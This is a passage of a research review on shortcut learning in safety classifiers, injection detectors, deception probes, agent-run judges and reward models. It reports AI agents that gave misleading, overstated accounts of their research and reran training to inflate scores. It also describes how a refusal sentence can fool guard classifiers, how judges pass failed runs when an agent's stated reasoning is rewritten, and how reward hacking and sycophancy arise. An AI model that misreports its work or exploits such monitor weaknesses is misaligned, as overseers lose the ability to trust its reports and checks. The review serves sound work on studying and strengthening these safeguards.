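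Their most useful experiment removes the trigger words from a set of harmless prompts and leaves the detectors unchanged.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, with trigger words | Without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues take this as causal evidence that surface wording drives the detectors' decisions. The evidence is convincing for PromptGuard 2 and ProtectAI v2, which lost more than half of their false alarms. The other three detectors kept most of theirs, so something else in these prompts must be triggering them.

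Models may also rely on where text appears in the prompt, a cue that no list of suspicious words would reveal. Li and colleagues also tested language models that were themselves fine-tuned to resist injections, giving them two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without the defence, the figures were 0.5% and 4%. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

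*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows how narrowly counterexamples, the obvious remedy, can work. One of the paper's detectors reached an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from its own source, yet flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. No detector trained for the paper could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of those prompts, at any threshold. At the most favourable threshold, two neural networks flagged 23% and 28%, and a classifier based on word counts flagged 24%. As with commits, the networks had little or no advantage over counting words.

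Shire and Kim then expanded the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts constructed in a similar way, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained, however many examples they added. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples rather than the absence of an attack. Both test sets overrepresent difficult cases, so these figures are not estimates of how often the detectors would block ordinary users.

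### Refusals in harmful answers

Some classifiers check a language model's answers instead of the prompts. Developers train them on harmful and harmless answers to harmful requests. They often get the harmless answers from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse, and the harmful ones from a model without it. This way of collecting data makes refusals correlate with the harmless label.

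Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted how often refusals are labelled "harmful" in two data collections. WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and none is labelled "harmful". In the second collection, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are. The labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But an answer can include a sentence of refusal and still provide the harmful content, and the training data contain almost no such answers.

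The researchers added a refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

| Classifier | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
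|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Research on commit messages lacks this kind of experiment, which controls for the edit itself. WildGuard classifies only 67% of the unedited answers as harmful, so the added sentences eliminate more than half of its correct detections.

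The last two classifiers hardly reacted to refusals in particular. Their training dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 additional safe answers that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. This variety may have weakened the link between refusals and the harmless label. But the classifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

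LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed the relevant training data, changed between 6% and 18% of their verdicts. The low end of that range is hard to interpret, because control sentences alone changed up to 5.7% of verdicts in other classifiers. Smaller models were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

Five of the classifiers also label whether an answer refuses the request. When a refusal sentence changed the verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal label in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the classifier. Confusing the edited answers with refusals therefore does not fully explain the changed verdicts.

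To correct the shortcut, Feng and colleagues used sparse complementary masking. They gave every neuron and attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) an on/off switch and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training then sorted these components into two sets. The first had to reproduce the model's correct verdicts on its own, and the second had to reproduce its mistakes on answers with an added refusal. They then permanently switched off the second set, which contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

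The correction reduced the average share of verdicts changed by a refusal from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven classifiers. It also worked on other datasets and when the refusal appeared elsewhere in the answer. The classifiers remained about as good at recognising real refusals.

The corrected classifiers call more answers harmful in general. Average recall on unedited answers rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed almost the same, which implies that precision fell by roughly six percentage points. This shift would prevent some of the errors by itself, but it cannot account for most of WildGuard's improvement from 37.7% to 2.9%. The researchers also used the same three sentences to find the components and to test the result. They knew the cue in advance, and as with the corrections for image classifiers, somebody has to discover the shortcut before the method can correct for it.

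### Judges that prefer an apology

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to compare two answers and say which is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges on pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to one. The correct verdict was a tie, but most judges preferred the answer with the apology, by a margin of up to 98%.

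The effect is much smaller in realistic comparisons, where the two answers come from different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Longer wording made almost no difference, contrary to a common belief about model judges. One judge, Command R, marked apologetic answers down, and the larger Command R Plus hardly reacted to them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the individual figures are weak evidence about today's judges.

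Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to cues such as apologies. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human verdicts by detecting apologies. A panel of several judges agreed better with people and was less sensitive to these cues, but did not eliminate the problem.

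### Probes that read the format

A probe that reads a model's internal activations can have these problems too, because it also learns from labelled examples, and activations encode format and style as well as content. This is true even though nobody writes activations directly and the model may represent harm or dishonesty internally when its output looks innocent.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. On new prompts from the datasets used in training, the probes were at least 98% accurate, and a classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for a weapon became a request for bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of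 these new prompts as harmless. After the language model rephrased some of the same prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

The probes also missed malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets. One detected none of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection, although it had scored 99.4% on data from the same sources as its training data.

Other probes are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. Her probe for Llama 3.1 8B separated the two almost perfectly. But when she rewrote chat messages in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the test prompts written in a conversational form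 as tests.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the 94.5% fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. This shows that separating the cue from the label in the training data can work, but purpose may not have been the only remaining difference. All the chat messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection, and all the test prompts came from others. The retrained probe could have learned to recognise the source, just as the X-ray network recognised the hospital.

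*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds a stricter control for the same task. A direction built to contain no information about testing still achieves much of the published performance of such probes.

Probes for lies and deception have similar weaknesses. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports that deception probes often react to harmless sarcasm or recitation. The most thorough test is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues. Lapuschkin also led the work on copyright tags in horse photographs.

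They asked three language models factual questions twice, first as an ordinary assistant and then in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models gave true answers as assistants and false ones in the roles. A probe could therefore classify every answer correctly by detecting the instruction to play a role. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role instruction. In another test, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction.

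The table shows the AUC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Role instruction reveals the label | Same role instruction for both answers | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
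| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false answers to the same instructions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, plus cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes look equally good in the first column of results, but in the last column all four classify the obedient answer as true. When language models answer truthfully, they are usually also following instructions, so compliance predicts truth in most training data.

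Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the bottom row. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate truth from compliance. The 0.98 in the middle column is more impressive because the probe's training data contained no roles. They still expect other cues to exist. An earlier probe for another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored almost perfectly on all their tests for specific cues but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role instruction.

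Their results also depend on defining a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying would want a probe that ignores answers the model gives in character.

A probe can do poorly on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, such as concealing insider trading. When the probe could use only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions in the activations, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new task. Ordinary training had therefore mixed a signal that transfers with others that do not. Finding the right directions required labelled examples of the new task, and ranking directions by the original probe's weights did not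 work. A language model could pick out directions likely to transfer by interpreting them.

### When an agent describes its own work

The closest parallel to a commit message is the report an AI agent writes about its own work. The agent has information about what it did, and its report is short and easy to read, while the work may consist of thousands of lines of code and logs. Someone who has to judge many agent runs will be tempted to rely on the reports.

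*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what such reports can be like. The authors' organisation, Epoch AI, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

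The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing and for some of its measurements, and Sol didn't mention it. Both described their own techniques in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the reports "weren't directly untrue", but their omissions would have misled a reader. The commit message for a silent fix also misleads by omission, although it understates the importance of the change, whereas these reports overstated the importance of the work.

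This case meets the last two conditions because the party being judged wrote the account and it was misleading. The case doesn't show that a classifier would have learned to trust such accounts, because people checked the work. Evidence on that comes from language models that judge agents' runs.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. An agent can tell the customer that everything is settled when the booking has failed. With a general set of criteria, a 7-billion-parameter judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs. With criteria developed from runs whose real outcome was known, it passed 11.5%. These results are better evidence that a judge can pass failed runs than that the new criteria help. The evidence for the criteria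 is weak because the whole difference comes from three runs, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment with swapped commit messages. The researchers rewrote only an agent's stated reasoning, leaving its actions and their results unchanged, and judges accepted many more failed runs.

Labelling can make this worse. If the people who label runs for training also rely on the agents' reports, a classifier that accepts overstated reports will score higher on tests, much as happens with keyword-labelled commits. Labels based on outcomes, like the database check, avoid this.

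### Where the parallel fails

Most inputs to safety classifiers have no separate field for the cue, so removing it is harder than deleting a commit message.

| Input | Possible cue | Can a developer remove the cue and keep the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Message | Yes |
| Prompt | Particular words, question form, position | Often not, because the same words express the request |
| Answer | Sentence of refusal | Partly, but a real refusal may contain little else |
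| Activations | Format, source, compliance with instructions | Only indirectly, by varying the cue in the training data |
| Agent's run | The agent's report | Mostly, if an independent log records its actions |

Some content, such as a threat or a racial insult, does harm through its wording, so a classifier that responds to the words is responding to harmful content. The form of a sentence can also matter because it can reflect the writer's purpose. For example, a request to write a threatening letter is an instruction, while a request for advice on responding to one may be a question. Some of the influence of harm-related words on WildGuard was legitimate, which helps explain why it missed more harmful prompts when that influence was subtracted.

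Researchers can cleanly separate a commit's message from its code and train a classifier on each, but they can't split a prompt in a comparable way. They have to change one property of the prompt while keeping its meaning the same, as Wang and colleagues did with their innocent requests. Whether the meaning stayed the same is a matter of judgement, and researchers often leave the rewriting to another language model. A low score without the cue is therefore harder to interpret for prompts than for commits.

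Agents' reports are closer to commit messages, because developers can withhold the report and show a classifier only the actions. But this may make the classifier much less effective. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning can far outperform those that see only its actions and output. It also cites cases where automatic checks of the final state gave credit to runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing.

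In Epoch AI's experiment, the agents' final reports were misleading, but the transcripts of their work showed that both had recognised that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A classifier that ignored everything the agents had written would have missed the clearest evidence against them.

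## Reward models: where the diagnosis carries over and where it changes

A safety classifier learns from labels on single texts, while a reward model usually learns from choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model can use any feature that is more common in the preferred answers as a cue, and the training loss determines how much weight that cue gets.

### How length earns a weight of its own

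Developers train most reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and the training loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model uses the same logistic loss as the commit example, applied to the difference between the two answers' scores, which researchers call the margin. Whatever the answers have in common cancels out, so a cue can gain weight only if it differs between them.

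Suppose raters always choose the better answer and pay no attention to length. The longer answer happens to be better in 70% of pairs, because thorough answers tend to run longer. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its judgement of quality picks the better answer in only 75% of pairs, whatever their length. Each feature adds its weight to the margin when it favours the chosen answer and subtracts it otherwise. The weights that minimise the loss are then the log odds that each feature is right:

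- length: ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85
- quality: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

The table varies how well the model judges quality. The last column covers pairs in which the shorter answer looks better to the model.

| Quality judgement is right | Weight of quality | Weight of length | Probability given to the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 44% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 79% |

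Length gets a weight of 0.85 although no rater cared about it. Training worked correctly, because length carries information about quality that the model cannot get from the text in any other way. Better judgement of quality doesn't lower the weight of length, but it can outweigh length. The model in the top row ranks answers purely by length, because length decides the ranking whenever it disagrees with the model's judgement of quality.

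The same reasoning applies to agreement with the user. If users are right more often than not, answers that agree with them are usually better, so training gives agreement a positive weight, which also raises the scores of agreeing answers when the user is wrong.

### What the cues predict

A rule that picks the preferred answer from a single cue is a rough counterpart to the message-only classifier. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from a collection used to train several strong open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These cues are much weaker than a commit message. If nothing else distinguished the answers, their weights in the Bradley-Terry model would be about 0.64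 and 0.18.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this collection. They had a language model add one cue to an answer and then remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. Across five cues (length, structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness), the cue's presence correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12.

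Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that models may turn small imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because when two answers differ only in one cue, even a tiny weight on that cue decides every comparison. A model can therefore choose the structured version nearly every time without relying much on structure. Disagreement with the human majority is better evidence of a fault. The reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for structure. Structure had the larger imbalance in the training data, but people do like structured answers.

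Other cues come from how researchers assembled the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a collection, with each pair included 20 times and held out five times. They measured how far the model had memorised a pair by comparing its accuracy on that pair when it was included and when it was held out. They then tried to predict the accuracy from features such as length, politeness and the source of the answers. These features explained 52% of the variation in accuracy on held-out pairs in one collection and 38% in another.

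The answers in the first collection came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor was which model had written each answer. The reward model tended to give higher scores to answers from the language models that people preferred. As with the X-ray network that recognised the hospital, the source is informative within the collection but useless for comparing two answers from the same model. The reward model also memorised many of the comparisons that a usually better language model had lost.

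The same language model wrote every answer in the second collection, so this cue was unavailable. The reward model did much worse there on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics. The reward model had apparently memorised something particular to that wave.

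In both collections, the reward model favoured longer answers on unseen pairs and had to memorise cases where people preferred a short one. These results show associations, because the researchers applied an attribution method to the regression models and did not edit the answers. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that they still respond to such cues. To measure agreement with the user, they took questions that a model ranked correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. The models also rewarded or penalised the styles of particular language models, but the correlations averaged only about 0.1. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward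 models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on.

### Whether the reward depends on the prompt

A stricter partial-input test would train a reward model on the answers alone, without the prompts. None of these studies did this, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They made two longer versions of good answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from what the user had asked. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher in 50.0% of cases, the same as guessing.

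The test was small and the drift was mild, so this doesn't show that the model ignores prompts altogether. But the training data make the result plausible. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and usually stay on topic, so relevance seldom distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Lu and colleagues also built a separate measure of how well an answer fits its prompt, and it picked the preferred answer only 48.7% of the time.

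### Remedies for cues that someone has named

Most remedies require developers to say in advance which cues they want to suppress. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, present a method called PRISM that handles several cues at once. It changes the loss to

L = −log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K measures how similar the two answers' cues are and is close to 1 when they match. Subtracting it trains the model towards a larger margin on such pairs, where the cues cannot explain the preference. R penalises any correlation between the reward and a cue across a batch of answers. The researchers kept both λs at or below 0.1, so subtracting K can strengthen a pair's gradient by at most about 11%. The correlation penalty may therefore have the larger effect.

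PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and agreement close to zero on the RM-Bench benchmark. Its training loss penalises such correlations, so this is a weak test of whether it judges content better. At RM-Bench's hard level, a correct answer in a plain style is compared with a wrong one in a more elaborate style, and a model that judges by style scores below 50%. PRISM scored 46.9%, lower than several models that don't use it. The cues it is trained to ignore also include GPT-4o's rating of how helpful each answer is, which a reward should take into account.

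Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. They compute the difference between its average internal activations for long and short versions of correct answers, then remove the component along that difference from each activation. P-ClArC corrects image classifiers the same way, but also adds back an average value. In an older reward model, the method reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the models' bias against answers that express uncertainty and, in several models, their preference for options in certain positions.

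The researchers could not use this correction to make the models less likely to side with users who were wrong without also making them less likely to side with users who were right, or causing other harm. They therefore distinguish simple biases, which a single direction captures well enough to correct, from complex ones that are mixed up with useful signals.

Another approach changes the weight of each training pair. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use fixed rules to strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen answer while preserving its content. They then measure how far the margin moves. If s is the average change, plus a penalty when the preference flips, the pair's weight in training is

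w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing a list's formatting lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.7, for example, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, accuracy at the hard level of RM-Bench was 38.5%, below the 41.3% without reweighting. With continual updates it reached 50.0%, which is a clear improvement but no better than guessing.

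Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add counterexamples: they rewrite rejected answers to include a cue and train the model to keep preferring the original chosen answer. The model's disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the training taught the model to penalize structure, which people like.

### Remedies for unknown cues

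Few developers would think to list Verhoeven and colleagues' recruitment wave as a cue. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a list of cues by specifying what should matter. For each question, a language model names qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, which produces new pairs in which the better answer is known.

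The method, CROME, also teaches the reward model when to be indifferent. It takes two answers, for example about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy, and attaches them to an unrelated question about computer cables. Both answers are now equally useless, so the loss for the pair is

L = −½ [log σ(margin) + log σ(−margin)]

which is smallest when the margin is zero. A model that still scores one answer higher is responding to something other than how well it answers the question, and training corrects this without anyone having to identify the cue.

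Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 761 benchmark pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME raised accuracy from 63.5% to 83.2%, but some of its rewrites made answers more concise, so part of this gain may come from training that dealt with length directly. A benchmark of meaning-preserving edits, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text, better tests whether the method can reduce biases nobody named. CROME was not explicitly trained on these edits, and it improved accuracy on 21 of the 23 kinds.

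Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, tries to strengthen the influence of the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each training prompt has four answers from different sources, so the decoder learns to use what the answers share and to ignore differences of style. Its reconstruction error, s, measures how poorly an answer fits the prompt, and the reward model's loss becomes

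L = −log σ(margin + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

When the chosen answer fits its prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative, and the pair has more influence on training. When it fits worse, the pair has less influence. In the off-topic test, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.2%.

This creates a problem with harmful requests, because a refusal does not do what the prompt asks. Lu and colleagues switched the extra term off for the most extreme pairs, but accuracy on safety questions still fell.

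The table gives each method's main result. The rows are not a ranking, because the base models, training data and tests differ. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench all measure how often a reward model puts the better answer first.

| Method | Does someone have to name the cue? | Main result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Ye and colleagues) | Yes | RewardBench: 84.7% to 87.8% | Below 50% at RM-Bench's hard level |
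| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | Yes | RewardBench 2: 70.1% to 69.3%, with less bias | Fails for agreement |
| DynaCF (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | RM-Bench: 69.0% to 73.1% | Alters only the chosen answers |
| Added counterexamples (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Yes | Disagreement with people: 39.4% to 32.5% | Overcorrects for structure |
| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | No | RewardBench: 81.2% to 87.8% | Relies on another model's idea of quality |
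| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | No | RewardBench: 83.2% to 86.8% | Safety questions: 89.7% to 88.2% |

### How policy training enlarges a small bias

A commit classifier that relies on messages does not change the commits it receives, but a reward model affects its own future inputs. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the model whose outputs it scores, called the policy. The policy therefore tends to produce any cue that raises the score, even if it has no intention to deceive.

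Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far this goes. Developers normally limit how far the policy may move from the original model. Under that limit, the ideal trained policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the original model's probability, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

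If the original model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and the reward is 0.5 higher for each answer that agrees, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e^(0.5β).

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

Every row uses the same reward model. Its bias might reduce accuracy only slightly on test pairs, where large differences in quality can outweigh it, but still determine most of what a strongly optimised policy writes.

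In general, the share of agreeing answers changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where g is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. The average reward settles the direction only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if correcting the user earns more on average.

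The effect also depends on how often the original model agrees with the false claim. If it does so only once in 1,000 answers, a β of 5 raises the share to just 1.2%. Shapira and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies when developers leave the model unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of several answers. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every setup they examined.

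Answer length is a practical example. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compares small policies trained with different rewards. The policy trained with a preference-based reward model averaged 710 words per answer, while one trained with a reward based on similarity in meaning averaged 258. The longer answers earned high rewards, but human graders often disliked their wordiness.

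### When people value part of the cue

Deleting the commit message removes useful information, but developers can define a classifier's task so that only the code counts. They can't exclude length and structure from a reward model's task in the same way, because both affect how good an answer is. A recipe is easier to follow as a list, and some questions need a long explanation. If longer answers are better on average, even a perfect reward will correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero makes the reward worse.

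Srivastava and colleagues' comparison includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from the rest of the reward. A policy trained with ODIN wrote answers about half as long as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Even after adjusting for length, its win rate against a reference model was lower (41.5% versus 52.4%), so removing the length cue apparently removed some quality too.

Developers can also overcorrect when they choose training data. Fein and colleagues found a penalty on length in several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. When the researchers made a correct maths solution wordier, these models became more likely to rank a shorter wrong solution above it.

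The right amount of a cue also depends on the request. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs answers in different styles with prompts that call for each style. For example, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation of it for teenagers at a safety workshop. A model cannot do well on this test if it always favours one style or has learned to ignore style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong open reward model, averaged 70%.

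### No outside record of the right answer

Commit labels contain many errors, but researchers can check them against CVE records or have experts audit them. In preference data, the label is the rater's choice. If a rater picks a flattering answer over a more accurate one, the label correctly records what the rater preferred, and no public catalogue shows that the rater should have chosen differently.

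Raters also want different things. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' individual objectives can confound preference data, since those objectives may influence both what users ask and which answers they like. In Verhoeven and colleagues' first collection, many of the pairs that the reward model ranked only moderately well were about divisive political topics, where the preferred answer depends on the user's views. An expert audit could not correct those labels, because there may be no single right label.

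Some checks are still possible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing for correlations that suggest a rater's state at the time affected the choice. When a question has a verifiable answer, researchers can compare preferences with that answer, as Fein and colleagues did with mathematics. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from such tasks, while many important uses of reward models involve answers that are hard to verify.

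### A shortcut or the wrong goal

In reward hacking, a policy earns high rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Ye and colleagues treat it as shortcut learning, in which the raters want the right thing but the reward model learns a cue that correlates with it. Fein and colleagues object that this view neglects failures that come from misspecifying the reward. If the raters themselves reward flattery, a model that predicts them perfectly will reward it too, and more comparisons from the same raters would not expose a fault.

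Shapira and colleagues distinguish cases by where the reward comes from. When a program checks whether an answer is correct, a reward that favours wrong answers means that somebody specified the check badly. A reward model trained on preferences is supposed to reflect its raters, so a systematic bias can accurately reflect their choices. Policy training can amplify either kind of error, so we cannot tell which one made a policy flattering from the flattery alone.

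Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differ only in the cue can help distinguish a shortcut from a misspecified goal. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models preferred jargon and vague claims much more often than people did, which fits a shortcut. They preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, which better fits a misspecified goal. That second fit is imperfect, though, because the models and the human majority still disagreed on about 40% of the flattery pairs.

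Removing a cue that raters don't value brings the reward model closer to their preferences. If raters do value the cue, removing it moves the model away from their preferences, and developers have to justify the removal on other grounds, such as accuracy. CROME can have either effect, because its criteria for which qualities count come from a language model. If raters like flattery and those criteria leave it out, training on them changes the goal of training as well as correcting any shortcut.
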